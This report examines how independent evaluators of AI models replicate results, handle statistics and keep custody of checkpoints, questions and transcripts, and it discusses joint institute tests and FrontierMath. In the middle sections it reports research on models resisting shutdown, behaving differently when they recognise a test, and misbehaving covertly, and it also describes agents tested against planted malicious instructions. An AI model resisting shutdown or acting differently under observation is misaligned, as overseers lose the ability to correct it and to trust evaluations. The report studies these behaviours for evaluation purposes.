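# Replication and Chain of Custody in Independent Evaluations of AI Models

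## What independent evaluators do and why their results can differ

In an independent evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model tests it. Governments are most concerned with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research run these tests. They are usually called third-party evaluators, a term that also covers organisations that check a developer's own tests without designing new ones.

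Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and officials use them to judge companies' claims. But two teams can report different scores for what looks like the same model on the same test, and an outside finding can contradict the developer's. Some of these disagreements come from mistakes, but many come from ordinary choices that each team made differently and that the headline scores don't show. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on a draft guide to such testing in early 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

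### From checkpoint to reported number

An evaluation starts with a checkpoint, one saved version of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds). A model under development has many checkpoints, and outside teams generally test the one the developer gives them. The versions they test can also differ in their safeguards. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model alongside the version meant for release. A helpful-only model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so testing it better shows what the model can do, while testing the release version better shows what an ordinary user can get out of it. Teams that test different versions may therefore report very different scores.

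The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits how many steps or tokens (fragments of text, mostly a word or less) it may use. Changing the harness can change a score substantially, even when the model stays the same. When AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and keeps the harness simple so that results stay comparable from year to year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this understates the abilities of the newest models, which succeed so often without the cap that the measure stops working. For its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that scores would rise further with more.

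Elicitation is the effort a team puts into getting the model's best performance by rewording prompts, adjusting settings and sometimes giving the model a short round of extra training on similar tasks. Too little elicitation produces a score below what a determined user could reach. But a team that tunes its prompts on the same tasks it scores will overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Evaluators have more to settle when they test agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, names the agent's reliability, the design of its harness and the set-up of the sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which it works.

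The questions range from short items with known answers to "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable computer. Two teams that both say they test cyber capability may therefore be testing different things. AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is a poor guide to the rest. Test questions or answers can also leak to a model before or during the test. This is called contamination, and it lets the model score from memory. Evaluators commonly protect against it with a held-out set, which is a set of questions they keep from the developer. NIST has begun a testing programme on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The best documented contamination checks concern FrontierMath and SWE-bench, which are capability benchmarks rather than safety tests.

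Each attempt at a task is called a run, and its transcript records all the model's inputs, outputs and actions. Model outputs are partly random, so runs differ even with the same set-up. Teams vary in how many runs they make, how they handle runs that crashed, and whether they can read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. A grader then decides whether each run passed. The grader may be a program that looks for the hidden string, a human expert, or a second language model with a marking guide. AISI calibrates its language-model graders against experts' scores.

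Evaluators can report different scores even when they use the same transcripts and grader. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. An evaluator could therefore score the same ten transcripts at 30% or 69%, depending on whether partial progress counts. The statistical method also matters. In a February 2026 publication, NIST analyzed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks using a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. NIST found that this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches without such a model.

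### What ten runs can show

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as the earlier checkpoint. The institute took its results with the newer checkpoint as a sign that capabilities can jump between versions of one model without a new release. But chance alone could easily have produced the difference on this one attack.

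Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, takes the total of 9 successes in 20 runs as given. It calculates how often chance would divide those successes between two equally able checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The probability that the older checkpoint gets exactly 3 successes in its ten runs is C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960, or about 0.15, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Adding the more uneven splits (2 and 7, 1 and 8, 0 and 9) brings the sum to 0.185, and counting the mirror images, in which the older checkpoint does better, doubles it to a p-value of about 0.37. By convention, researchers call a difference real only if the p-value is below 0.05.

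Suppose the true success rates were in fact 30% and 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs per checkpoint as

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.3² ≈ 42,

or about 49 with a correction for small samples. With ten runs each, the same formula puts the chance of detection at roughly one in four. So the ten runs cannot show whether the checkpoint mattered, and they are equally poor evidence that it did not. AISI had one more observation on its side: the newer checkpoint finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. That points the same way, though even against ten straight failures by the older checkpoint it would give a p-value of only 0.21. Runs of up to 100 million tokens are expensive, which is presumably why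 there were not more of them.

### Four ways to check a result

When a result is in doubt, there are four kinds of check, and each answers a different doubt.

| Check | What the checkers do | The doubt it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Repeat the same test with the same code on the same model | Whether the first number was luck, or a slip in carrying out the test |
| Re-test | Run a new round of tests after a dispute, with one stated change | Whether that one factor, such as a prompt or a token limit, explains the result |
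| Replication | Test the same question as a different team, with its own implementation | Whether the finding depends on the first team's code and habits |
| Re-analysis | Apply new scoring or new statistics to existing transcripts or data | Whether the grader or the arithmetic produced the finding |

A re-run repeats any mistake in the original design. A replication avoids that problem, but a failed one has many possible causes because the second team changed everything at once. A re-test is better for finding the cause, provided the two sides share enough of their set-up to keep everything else constant. Re-analysis usually takes the fewest resources of the four and needs no access to the model, but it cannot recover anything that weak elicitation failed to bring out.

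The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation checks whether the developer's results reproduce, whether its tests measure what they are meant to measure, and whether its conclusions follow. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by other methods, which the outside assessor chooses. The third purpose is to lend the developer expertise or staff it lacks. The Forum lists "replication testing" under confirmation, but uses the term to mean re-executing the developer's evaluation, with identical prompts and scoring where resources permit, which is a re-run in the table's terms. The Forum reports that this often exposes implementation errors, biased scoring, or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. It also says that the work may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation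 of the original procedure, which are often difficult to get.

An assessor who confirms a developer's work within the developer's framework may miss the same problems the developer did. An assessor who tests robustness with new methods can find those problems, but if the two results conflict, the cause may be the methods rather than the model. The Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

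A 2025 dispute illustrates the re-test. Palisade Research, a US nonprofit, reported that some models resisted being shut down partway through a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had misread ambiguous instructions. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance disappeared in all three models tested once the researchers stated plainly that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade replied that its own "unambiguous" instructions had mostly reduced the resistance without ending it, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade said the most likely cause was training that teaches some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions.

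The DeepMind team changed more than one thing. It rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure, whereas Palisade had counted only successful interference. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week student project, separated the changes more cleanly. It first re-ran Palisade's public code on OpenAI's o4-mini and found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4% of 1,000, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p of about 0.06). It then substituted DeepMind-style instructions and found no resistance in another 100 runs, though a true rate of around 3% is still possible.

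The wording of the instructions therefore has a strong effect in this test. The re-test did not settle the question of motive. The DeepMind researchers did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and argued only that this environment was too noisy to measure one. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Palisade Research itself, in *Help keep AI under human control*, calls most results in behavioural research "existence proofs", meaning that they show a model can behave in some way under some conditions.

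### Models that recognise a test

The DeepMind researchers found that in a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once, the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle appeared in its chain of thought. When the instructions included advance warning of a shutdown, non-compliance was rarer, but this possibility appeared in 89% of the non-compliant runs.

Evaluation awareness means that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes verbalized awareness, which appears in the chain of thought, from unverbalized awareness, which does not. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo directly edited the o3 model's reasoning. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.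 Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals and found signs of unverbalized awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalized awareness. Apollo sells this kind of testing and was arguing for deeper access to models, so its conclusion that evaluators should always assume awareness deserves some caution. The o3 experiment is harder to discount because Apollo changed the suspected cause and the model's behaviour changed as a result.

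Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also lead two competent teams to different results, because a model may behave differently in a realistic harness than in an obviously artificial one. Re-running the same evaluation does not solve this, since the model sees the same signs of a test. Editing the model's reasoning or internal states can help, but for a closed model this requires access that only the developer can grant.

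### Custody of the model, the questions and the transcripts

All four checks depend on knowing what happened in the original test. A chain of custody records who held each piece of evidence and every change made to it. In AI evaluation, it covers three things.

The chain-of-custody record for the model identifies the checkpoint, which safeguards were on or off, whose computers ran it, and any update during testing. The record for the questions lists who wrote them, who has seen them, and when. Testing can break the chain of custody for the questions, because an evaluator who reaches the model through the developer's servers also sends the questions to those servers. This is one reason AISI has sought guarantees that developers will not log its tests. The record for the transcripts covers who stored them, whether the set is complete, and whether anyone removed or shortened parts such as the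 chain of thought.

A gap in one of these records rules out particular checks. Evaluators can't do a full re-analysis without complete transcripts, and they can't do a true re-run if the developer has withdrawn the checkpoint. They can still attempt a replication on a later version of the model, but the change of version could also explain any difference in the result.

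## Joint tests by government institutes, 2024 to 2026

Most custody problems disappear when the model's weights and the test questions are both public, because every team can hold an identical copy. Any difference between two teams' scores then comes from chance or from how each team ran the test. Government institutes began joint testing under those conditions in 2024, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has ten members and is now called NAAIMES, according to UK AISI (2026). It has run three joint exercises, and two of its members, Singapore and South Korea, later tested the same agents with separately built software.

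### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the work as a proof of concept. All three institutes ran two public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the passage does not answer some of the questions. Both measure capability rather than safety. The institutes acknowledged that both were probably too easy for current models, but this mattered little because they wanted to compare procedures.

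On GSM8K, each institute showed the model eight worked examples before every question and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first result was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The margins the UK and US institutes published (0.6 and 0.5 points) match one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. By the same calculation, the gap between Singapore and the US is more than six standard errors, so chance does not explain Singapore's lower score.

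The three teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to output parsing and token limits. When a model reasons step by step, its answer comes at the end of a long response, and a program called a parser extracts the final number for comparison with the answer key. If the token limit cuts the response short or the parser extracts the wrong number, a correct solution counts as a mistake. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The published account does not separate the effects of the two faults. The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the US score, about two standard errors, possibly because the UK used different worked examples.

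| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by even more. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall to measure how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much prompting mattered, and the US team had spent extra time tuning its prompt to the benchmark, so debugging could not have closed the gap. The UK score estimates how well the model reads with plain instructions, while the US score estimates how well it reads after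 an expert has worked on the prompt. Both can be accurate, and an average of the two would describe a set-up that nobody used. The remedy is to publish the prompting choices next to the score, and the institutes also reported how scores varied across prompting strategies. Even so, nobody can attribute the 9.4-point difference between the UK and US scores to step-by-step reasoning alone, because the instructions also differed.

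All three teams meant to use GSM8K to measure whether the model reached the right number, but Singapore's first score partly measured the parser and the token limit, an error that had to be corrected. A token limit can also be a deliberate choice, as with AISI's published cap of 2.5 million tokens per hacking task. It is an error when it cuts off answers without anyone noticing, because the team would not defend it after reading the transcripts. The logs were essential because the teams could not tell an error from a choice by looking at the score alone.

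Singapore AISI's list of steps that could prevent such confusion included pre-registration, in which teams file their experimental plans before testing. The network issued its own best-practice document in July 2026.

### Agreeing on the set-up first

For the second exercise, in February 2025, the members agreed on the prompts for the cyber tests at the outset and ran all the tests on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time that the members would otherwise have spent reconciling logs. In a parallel set of safety tests, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

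Grading was inconsistent even though the tests used a common set-up. The automated grader's results looked fairly similar across languages, but people who knew the languages reviewed the same responses and found discrepancies in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. Although the reviewers had detailed guides and had discussed the criteria at length, they still found room for different interpretations within a single language.

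### Graders and annotators in the third exercise

The third exercise tested agents. The network published the results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which agents used simulated tools to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the safe response was to refuse. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page contained a planted malicious instruction that the agent was supposed to ignore. The rest were vague or had a hidden risk, such as a request to post a batch of messages, one of which contained a password.

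Singapore ran each task once with each of two agents, Models A and B. Two language models (C and D) and human annotators from the national institutes then judged the same transcripts, so any disagreement had to come from the judging. In the terms of the previous section, this was a re-analysis.

Model C's pass-or-fail verdicts differed from the annotators' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D's differed in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. These rates are high for a pass-or-fail verdict. The annotators passed about 35% of runs overall, so a grader that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, only slightly more often than Model D did. The Mandarin appendix gives higher figures for the leakage tasks, 52% for Model C and 65% for Model D. Some appendices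 compare detailed outcome categories instead of pass or fail, which may be why these figures fall outside the main ranges.

Most of the reported causes of disagreement between the graders and the human annotators concern what to count as harmful. One task was to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified it as a harmless request. In other runs, the agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some graders passed it because the harm was incomplete. The graders were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both graders were stricter in Mandarin.

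The human verdicts were also inconsistent. Annotators disagreed over whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it, and some marked unclear cases as not applicable while others gave a verdict anyway. Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes agree on pass criteria for ambiguous tasks before they start. Singapore and Korea later did this.

### Prompts and faulty machines in the cyber tests

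The UK institute led the other strand, on hacking skills, and ran it with the EU AI Office and Australia. They gave two open-weight models, E and F, the 40 professional-level tasks in the Cybench benchmark and the 79 easier tasks in Intercode. Each model had ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

On Intercode, Model E's mean success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the prompt told it to reason in explicit steps, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the prompt added a worked example. On Cybench, where both models solved around a tenth of the tasks or fewer, neither prompt changed the mean by more than 1.5 points. The institutes also fitted a statistical model to all the variations at once, with tasks grouped by benchmark, and found no significant effect of the prompt. The drops on Intercode may therefore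 be noise. Because the institutes tested only two alternative prompts, the exercise could not show that prompt changes are harmless in general.

Doubling the token limit also barely improved these models' performance. That finding is now out of date, because newer models keep improving with far larger token budgets in AISI's simulated attacks.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, mattered for one of the two models, but the documents are inconsistent about which. In the detailed results, Model E gets worse at high temperatures while Model F barely changes. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary name Model F instead. The plotted scores and the statistical analysis both point to Model E, so the labels are probably swapped in the summaries.

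Faults in the test machines were more serious. In one Intercode task, the prompt referred to encrypt.txt, but the file on the machine was encrypt.py, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the machine could not reach an internet file that the reviewers could open in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A search for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" found signs of a machine fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's.

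At the success rates in the prompt comparison, those shares come to about 4% of all Model E's attempts and 17% of Model F's. If every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, Model F would have scored about 74% and Model E about 72%, reversing their ranking. These scores are upper bounds, because a model can cause a timeout itself and, as Seah and colleagues note, the affected tasks remained solvable by other routes. Still, the calculation shows that a fault can affect one model much more than another and so bias a comparison between them.

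A separate scan of the transcripts by a language model found failures of internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks and in very few easy ones. The tasks may have been hard partly because the machine was offline, or agents may have looked online once they were stuck. In either case, three institutes that share one set-up would all get the same depressed scores, so agreement between their scores would not have revealed these faults. The institutes found them by reading transcripts.

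### Singapore and Korea: shared criteria, separate pipelines

Singapore and Korea each built a pipeline (the harness, tools and scoring code) and ran the same scenarios through both, which let them test whether the set-up affected the results. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in the first round, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 43 of 109 runs in Singapore and 9 of 110 in Korea. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and agent software but did not isolate a single cause.

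The two institutes refined the test and repeated it with a different set of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reported the results in June 2026. The 12 scenarios, six from each institute, are ordinary office tasks with no attacker. In one, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also record that the agent's own company is considering suing the other company, and the agent must share this only with internal staff.

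Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, for 720 runs in total. They used the same models, scenarios, written criteria (5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task) and grader, which they call Model D. Model D also played the human user, who could give the agent missing details.

The rest of the setup differed. Singapore wrote its own pipeline, and Korea built on Inspect. Singapore's simulated user took turns talking directly with the agent, whereas in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore connected the agent to imitation or local versions of office tools, and Korea used some live services, such as a real Slack workspace. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, and steps do not convert exactly into messages. This was nearly a full replication, except that both used the same criteria and grader.

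The table gives the number of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore's six | B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore's six | C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Korea's six | A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Korea's six | B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| Korea's six | C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

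Five of the six pairs nearly match. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap comes from correctness. Model B missed 28 of 320 correctness criteria in Singapore and 46 of 320 in Korea. It met all 290 safety criteria in Singapore and 273 of the 274 that applied in Korea. In both countries, most of the incomplete runs missed only one criterion. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences in such cases, so a fall of less than 6 points in the share of correctness criteria met became a fall of 23 points in the share of complete runs.

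### Whether chance explains the gap

If all 120 runs are pooled, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 35 against 21. But the runs come from six scenarios, some much easier than others. On an onboarding task with a written policy on data sharing, Model B succeeded in all ten runs in each country. The right way to account for these differences in difficulty depends on what one wants to know.

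Suppose the question is whether the two pipelines differ on these particular scenarios. Each scenario should then be compared only with itself. The onboarding task drops out, since it shows no difference, and leaves 25 successes in 50 runs against 11 in 50. If the pipelines were equivalent, Singapore would expect half of the 36 successes, or 18. The standard deviation of that number is largest when the five remaining scenarios are equally difficult, in which case it is

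√(5 × (10 × 10 / 19) × 0.36 × 0.64) ≈ 2.5.

Singapore's 25 is nearly three standard deviations above 18, and with the usual correction for small counts, the p-value is below 0.01 regardless of how the successes are distributed among the five scenarios. But Model B's gap is the largest of the six in the table, and the largest of six gaps will look unusual more often than one chosen in advance. Adjusting for this raises the p-value to about 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

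Six scenarios are too few to establish, at the conventional 0.05 level, that Singapore's pipeline would give Model B higher scores on office tasks in general. Only five of them can show a difference, and even if Singapore's rate was higher in all five, the probability of five results in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. More runs of the same scenarios would not change that, so the institutes would have to write new ones.

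### Which conclusions survived

No model was fully correct and safe throughout in either pipeline. Model B was the safest in both. On Singapore's scenarios, it handled data without a lapse in 60 of 60 runs in one country and 59 of 60 in the other, while no other model did so in more than 34. Its lead on Korea's scenarios was much smaller (60% of runs against 46% for the next model in Singapore, and 53% against 40% in Korea). Either of these smaller leads could be due to chance, though Model B led in both countries.

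The finding that competent agents are not necessarily safe also held up. In one scenario, a customer presses a delivery agent for suppliers' names and prices. In both countries, Models A and C met at least 93% of the correctness criteria but less than 60% of the safety criteria, while Model B met all the safety criteria.

Model B's lead in fully correct runs did not replicate in Korea. In Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, Model B had 35 fully correct runs, Model C had 30 and Model A had 23. In Korea, Model B had the fewest, with 21 against 26 and 25 for the other two. The Korean differences are small enough to be chance, so the evidence supports the claim that Model B's lead disappeared, but not that it reversed. Model B still met the largest share of individual criteria in Korea. A company choosing the most reliable agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the Korean runs,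 depending on which measure it used.

Some of the close matches in the table also hide differences. Model C completed 10 and 11 runs on Korea's scenarios, yet it met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore and 74.2% in Korea. Part of this gap may come from which runs each country counted. Singapore excluded 17 runs of Korea's scenarios that hit the step limit, eight of them Model C's, while Korea recorded no such exclusions. If those eight runs counted as meeting no criteria, Singapore's figure would fall to 79.0%, much closer to Korea's. But the same rule would lower Model A's figure in Singapore to 81.3%, further from Korea's 90.2%, so exclusions cannot be the whole explanation.

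### What the logs settled and the criteria did not

Detailed criteria improved the grading. Reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with Model D on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. In the first round, the grader and the reviewers had disagreed on safety 18% of the time in both countries. In the network's third exercise, graders had disagreed with people on about a quarter of whole runs, compared with about 8% in Singapore's sample in June 2026.

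The remaining disputes were about whether a risk had come up at all. In one case, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing sensitive data, and it read only their titles. Given the same criteria, Model D marked this as safe, while the reviewer marked it as not applicable because the agent had never opened the text that contained the data. Both pipelines used Model D, so any mistake it makes consistently would appear in both sets of results and look like agreement.

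Exchanging logs in the pilot showed why Singapore's GSM8K score was low, and the corrected score confirmed the diagnosis. Agreeing on criteria in advance did not explain why Model B's scores varied. Baek and colleagues present the variation as a sign of "the difficulty of reproducibility" and do not trace it to a component. The simulated user, the live tools or the run limits could have caused it. So could an unannounced update to the model, since the institutes reached all three models through an API, a connection to a model on someone else's servers.

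The two institutes could narrow down the cause of the gap by reading their existing records of Model B's 39 incomplete Korean runs, which would show which criteria failed and at what point, much as the GSM8K logs did. They could then run a re-test with one Korean component, such as the tool for asking the user, put into Singapore's pipeline. If that component accounted for the whole gap, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 70 runs per version by the formula in the previous section, slightly more than the 60 that each institute ran. If several components each contributed a little, testing each one would require more runs.

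## Secret and leaked test questions: FrontierMath and SWE-bench

The first joint exercise between government institutes used public questions, so every team could check the others' work. But public questions are open to contamination, because developers train their models on public text. Evaluators can keep the questions secret instead, but then the results depend on who holds them. This section uses FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, to illustrate the difficulties of secrecy, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks taken from public code, to illustrate those of openness. Both are capability benchmarks, included because the custody of their questions is unusually well documented.

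### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of math problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the answer. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, and announced that it had scored just over 25%.

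Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms under which OpenAI paid for the problems. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had both the statements and the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. So a third team could replicate Epoch's measurements only if OpenAI agreed.

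Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then acknowledged the funding in its paper, in what The Decoder describes as a footnote, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. Epoch explained this in January 2025, after contributors and researchers had complained. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch concedes that many of them did not know.

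Access to the solutions does not prove that OpenAI used them. OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development, but nobody outside the company could check this. The usual safeguard is a held-out set, and none existed when OpenAI announced the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that he believed OpenAI's figure, but that Epoch could not vouch for the figure until it tested the model on held-out problems.

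Epoch then began preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still receive the problem statements. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is reasonable, because a company with good mathematicians and strong models can work out many of the answers or train a model on similar problems.

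Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later division of the problems that partly meets the objection. By then the benchmark had a base set (Tiers 1 to 3) and a harder, research-level set (Tier 4). OpenAI has the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in the base set and the solutions to 237 of them, so only Epoch holds the other 53 solutions. Of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20.

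### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch tested the model within days and measured about 10%. The two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | OpenAI's test, December 2024 | Epoch's test, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A preview of o3 | The released o3 |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own, with a Python tool |
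| Computing | High, amount not known to Epoch | About 100,000 tokens per problem at most |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 is a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and products, and that users cannot get as much computing as the preview had, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize, a nonprofit, had tested the preview on its own puzzles, where it scored 76% with restricted computing and 88% without the restriction. The public version scored 53% at its medium setting. These scores don't isolate the effect of the version either, since the computing changed too. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of that puzzle dataset.

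Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, gives better evidence about the role of computing. OpenAI (2025) reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems with a Python tool, and called the number provisional. Epoch measured 11% at the same "high" setting, also with a Python tool. A change of version is a less likely explanation here, because OpenAI published its score on the day it released the model. Glazer had the reasoning records from the high-scoring run and found that they were extremely long and that the model caught many of its own errors. OpenAI's Mark Chen had likewise attributed o3's 25% to "aggressive test-time compute", meaning heavy use of computing while the model works on an answer. BusinessGhana also reports that OpenAI had published a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch's.

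The change of problems probably mattered less. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 are among the later 290, the preview would have scored at least 45/290, or 16%, even if it had failed the other 110. If its correct answers included all ten problems that Epoch later published and removed from the private set, the minimum falls to 12%. So the change of problems could explain most of the gap only if the preview would have failed nearly all the added ones.

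Heavier use of computing, along with the harness that allowed it, is therefore the best supported cause. The change of version probably contributed too, but how much is unknown because no team has published a test of the released o3 in OpenAI's harness on the original 180 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the harness, the computing and the problem set as possible reasons but does not choose between them. None of these explanations requires leaked answers. But Epoch tested a different model and so could not confirm the announced 25%, which remains OpenAI's own result. Evaluators need separate evidence that the model they test is the one on sale.

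### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports the outcome, which was released on 12 June. Epoch corrected 123 problems in the base set and removed 5, and corrected 12 in Tier 4 and removed 7. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

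Scores rose on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. Higher scores were to be expected, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. If a third of the problems had errors of this kind, the highest possible score would have been about 67%, and a model that scored 50% would have solved three quarters of the sound problems.

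This affects comparisons over time more than comparisons between models. If a model was scored on the first version and its successor on the second, the difference between their scores includes the effect of the correction. Epoch has rescored some older models, and only those can be compared fairly with new ones. Testing on the first version had also changed in November 2025, when Epoch raised the token limit for each problem tenfold, to one million, because models kept running out. Epoch re-ran only some recent high scorers under the new limit.

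Epoch can trace these changes because it keeps a public changelog, which is a chain-of-custody record for the questions and the harness. In January 2026, for example, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch could re-grade the existing answers. The other had faulty wording, so Epoch had to run the corrected problem again, which it did for every model that had scored over 10%.

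The errors lasted so long partly because of the secrecy. Only Epoch and OpenAI could read most of the problems, so outside mathematicians could not find the mistakes. Even the ten published base problems included one with a faulty statement, and several models that correctly answered it as written were marked wrong. Secrecy is still the better choice for some tests, particularly where the questions themselves are hazardous, but an evaluator who keeps questions secret is solely responsible for checking them.

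### How OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified

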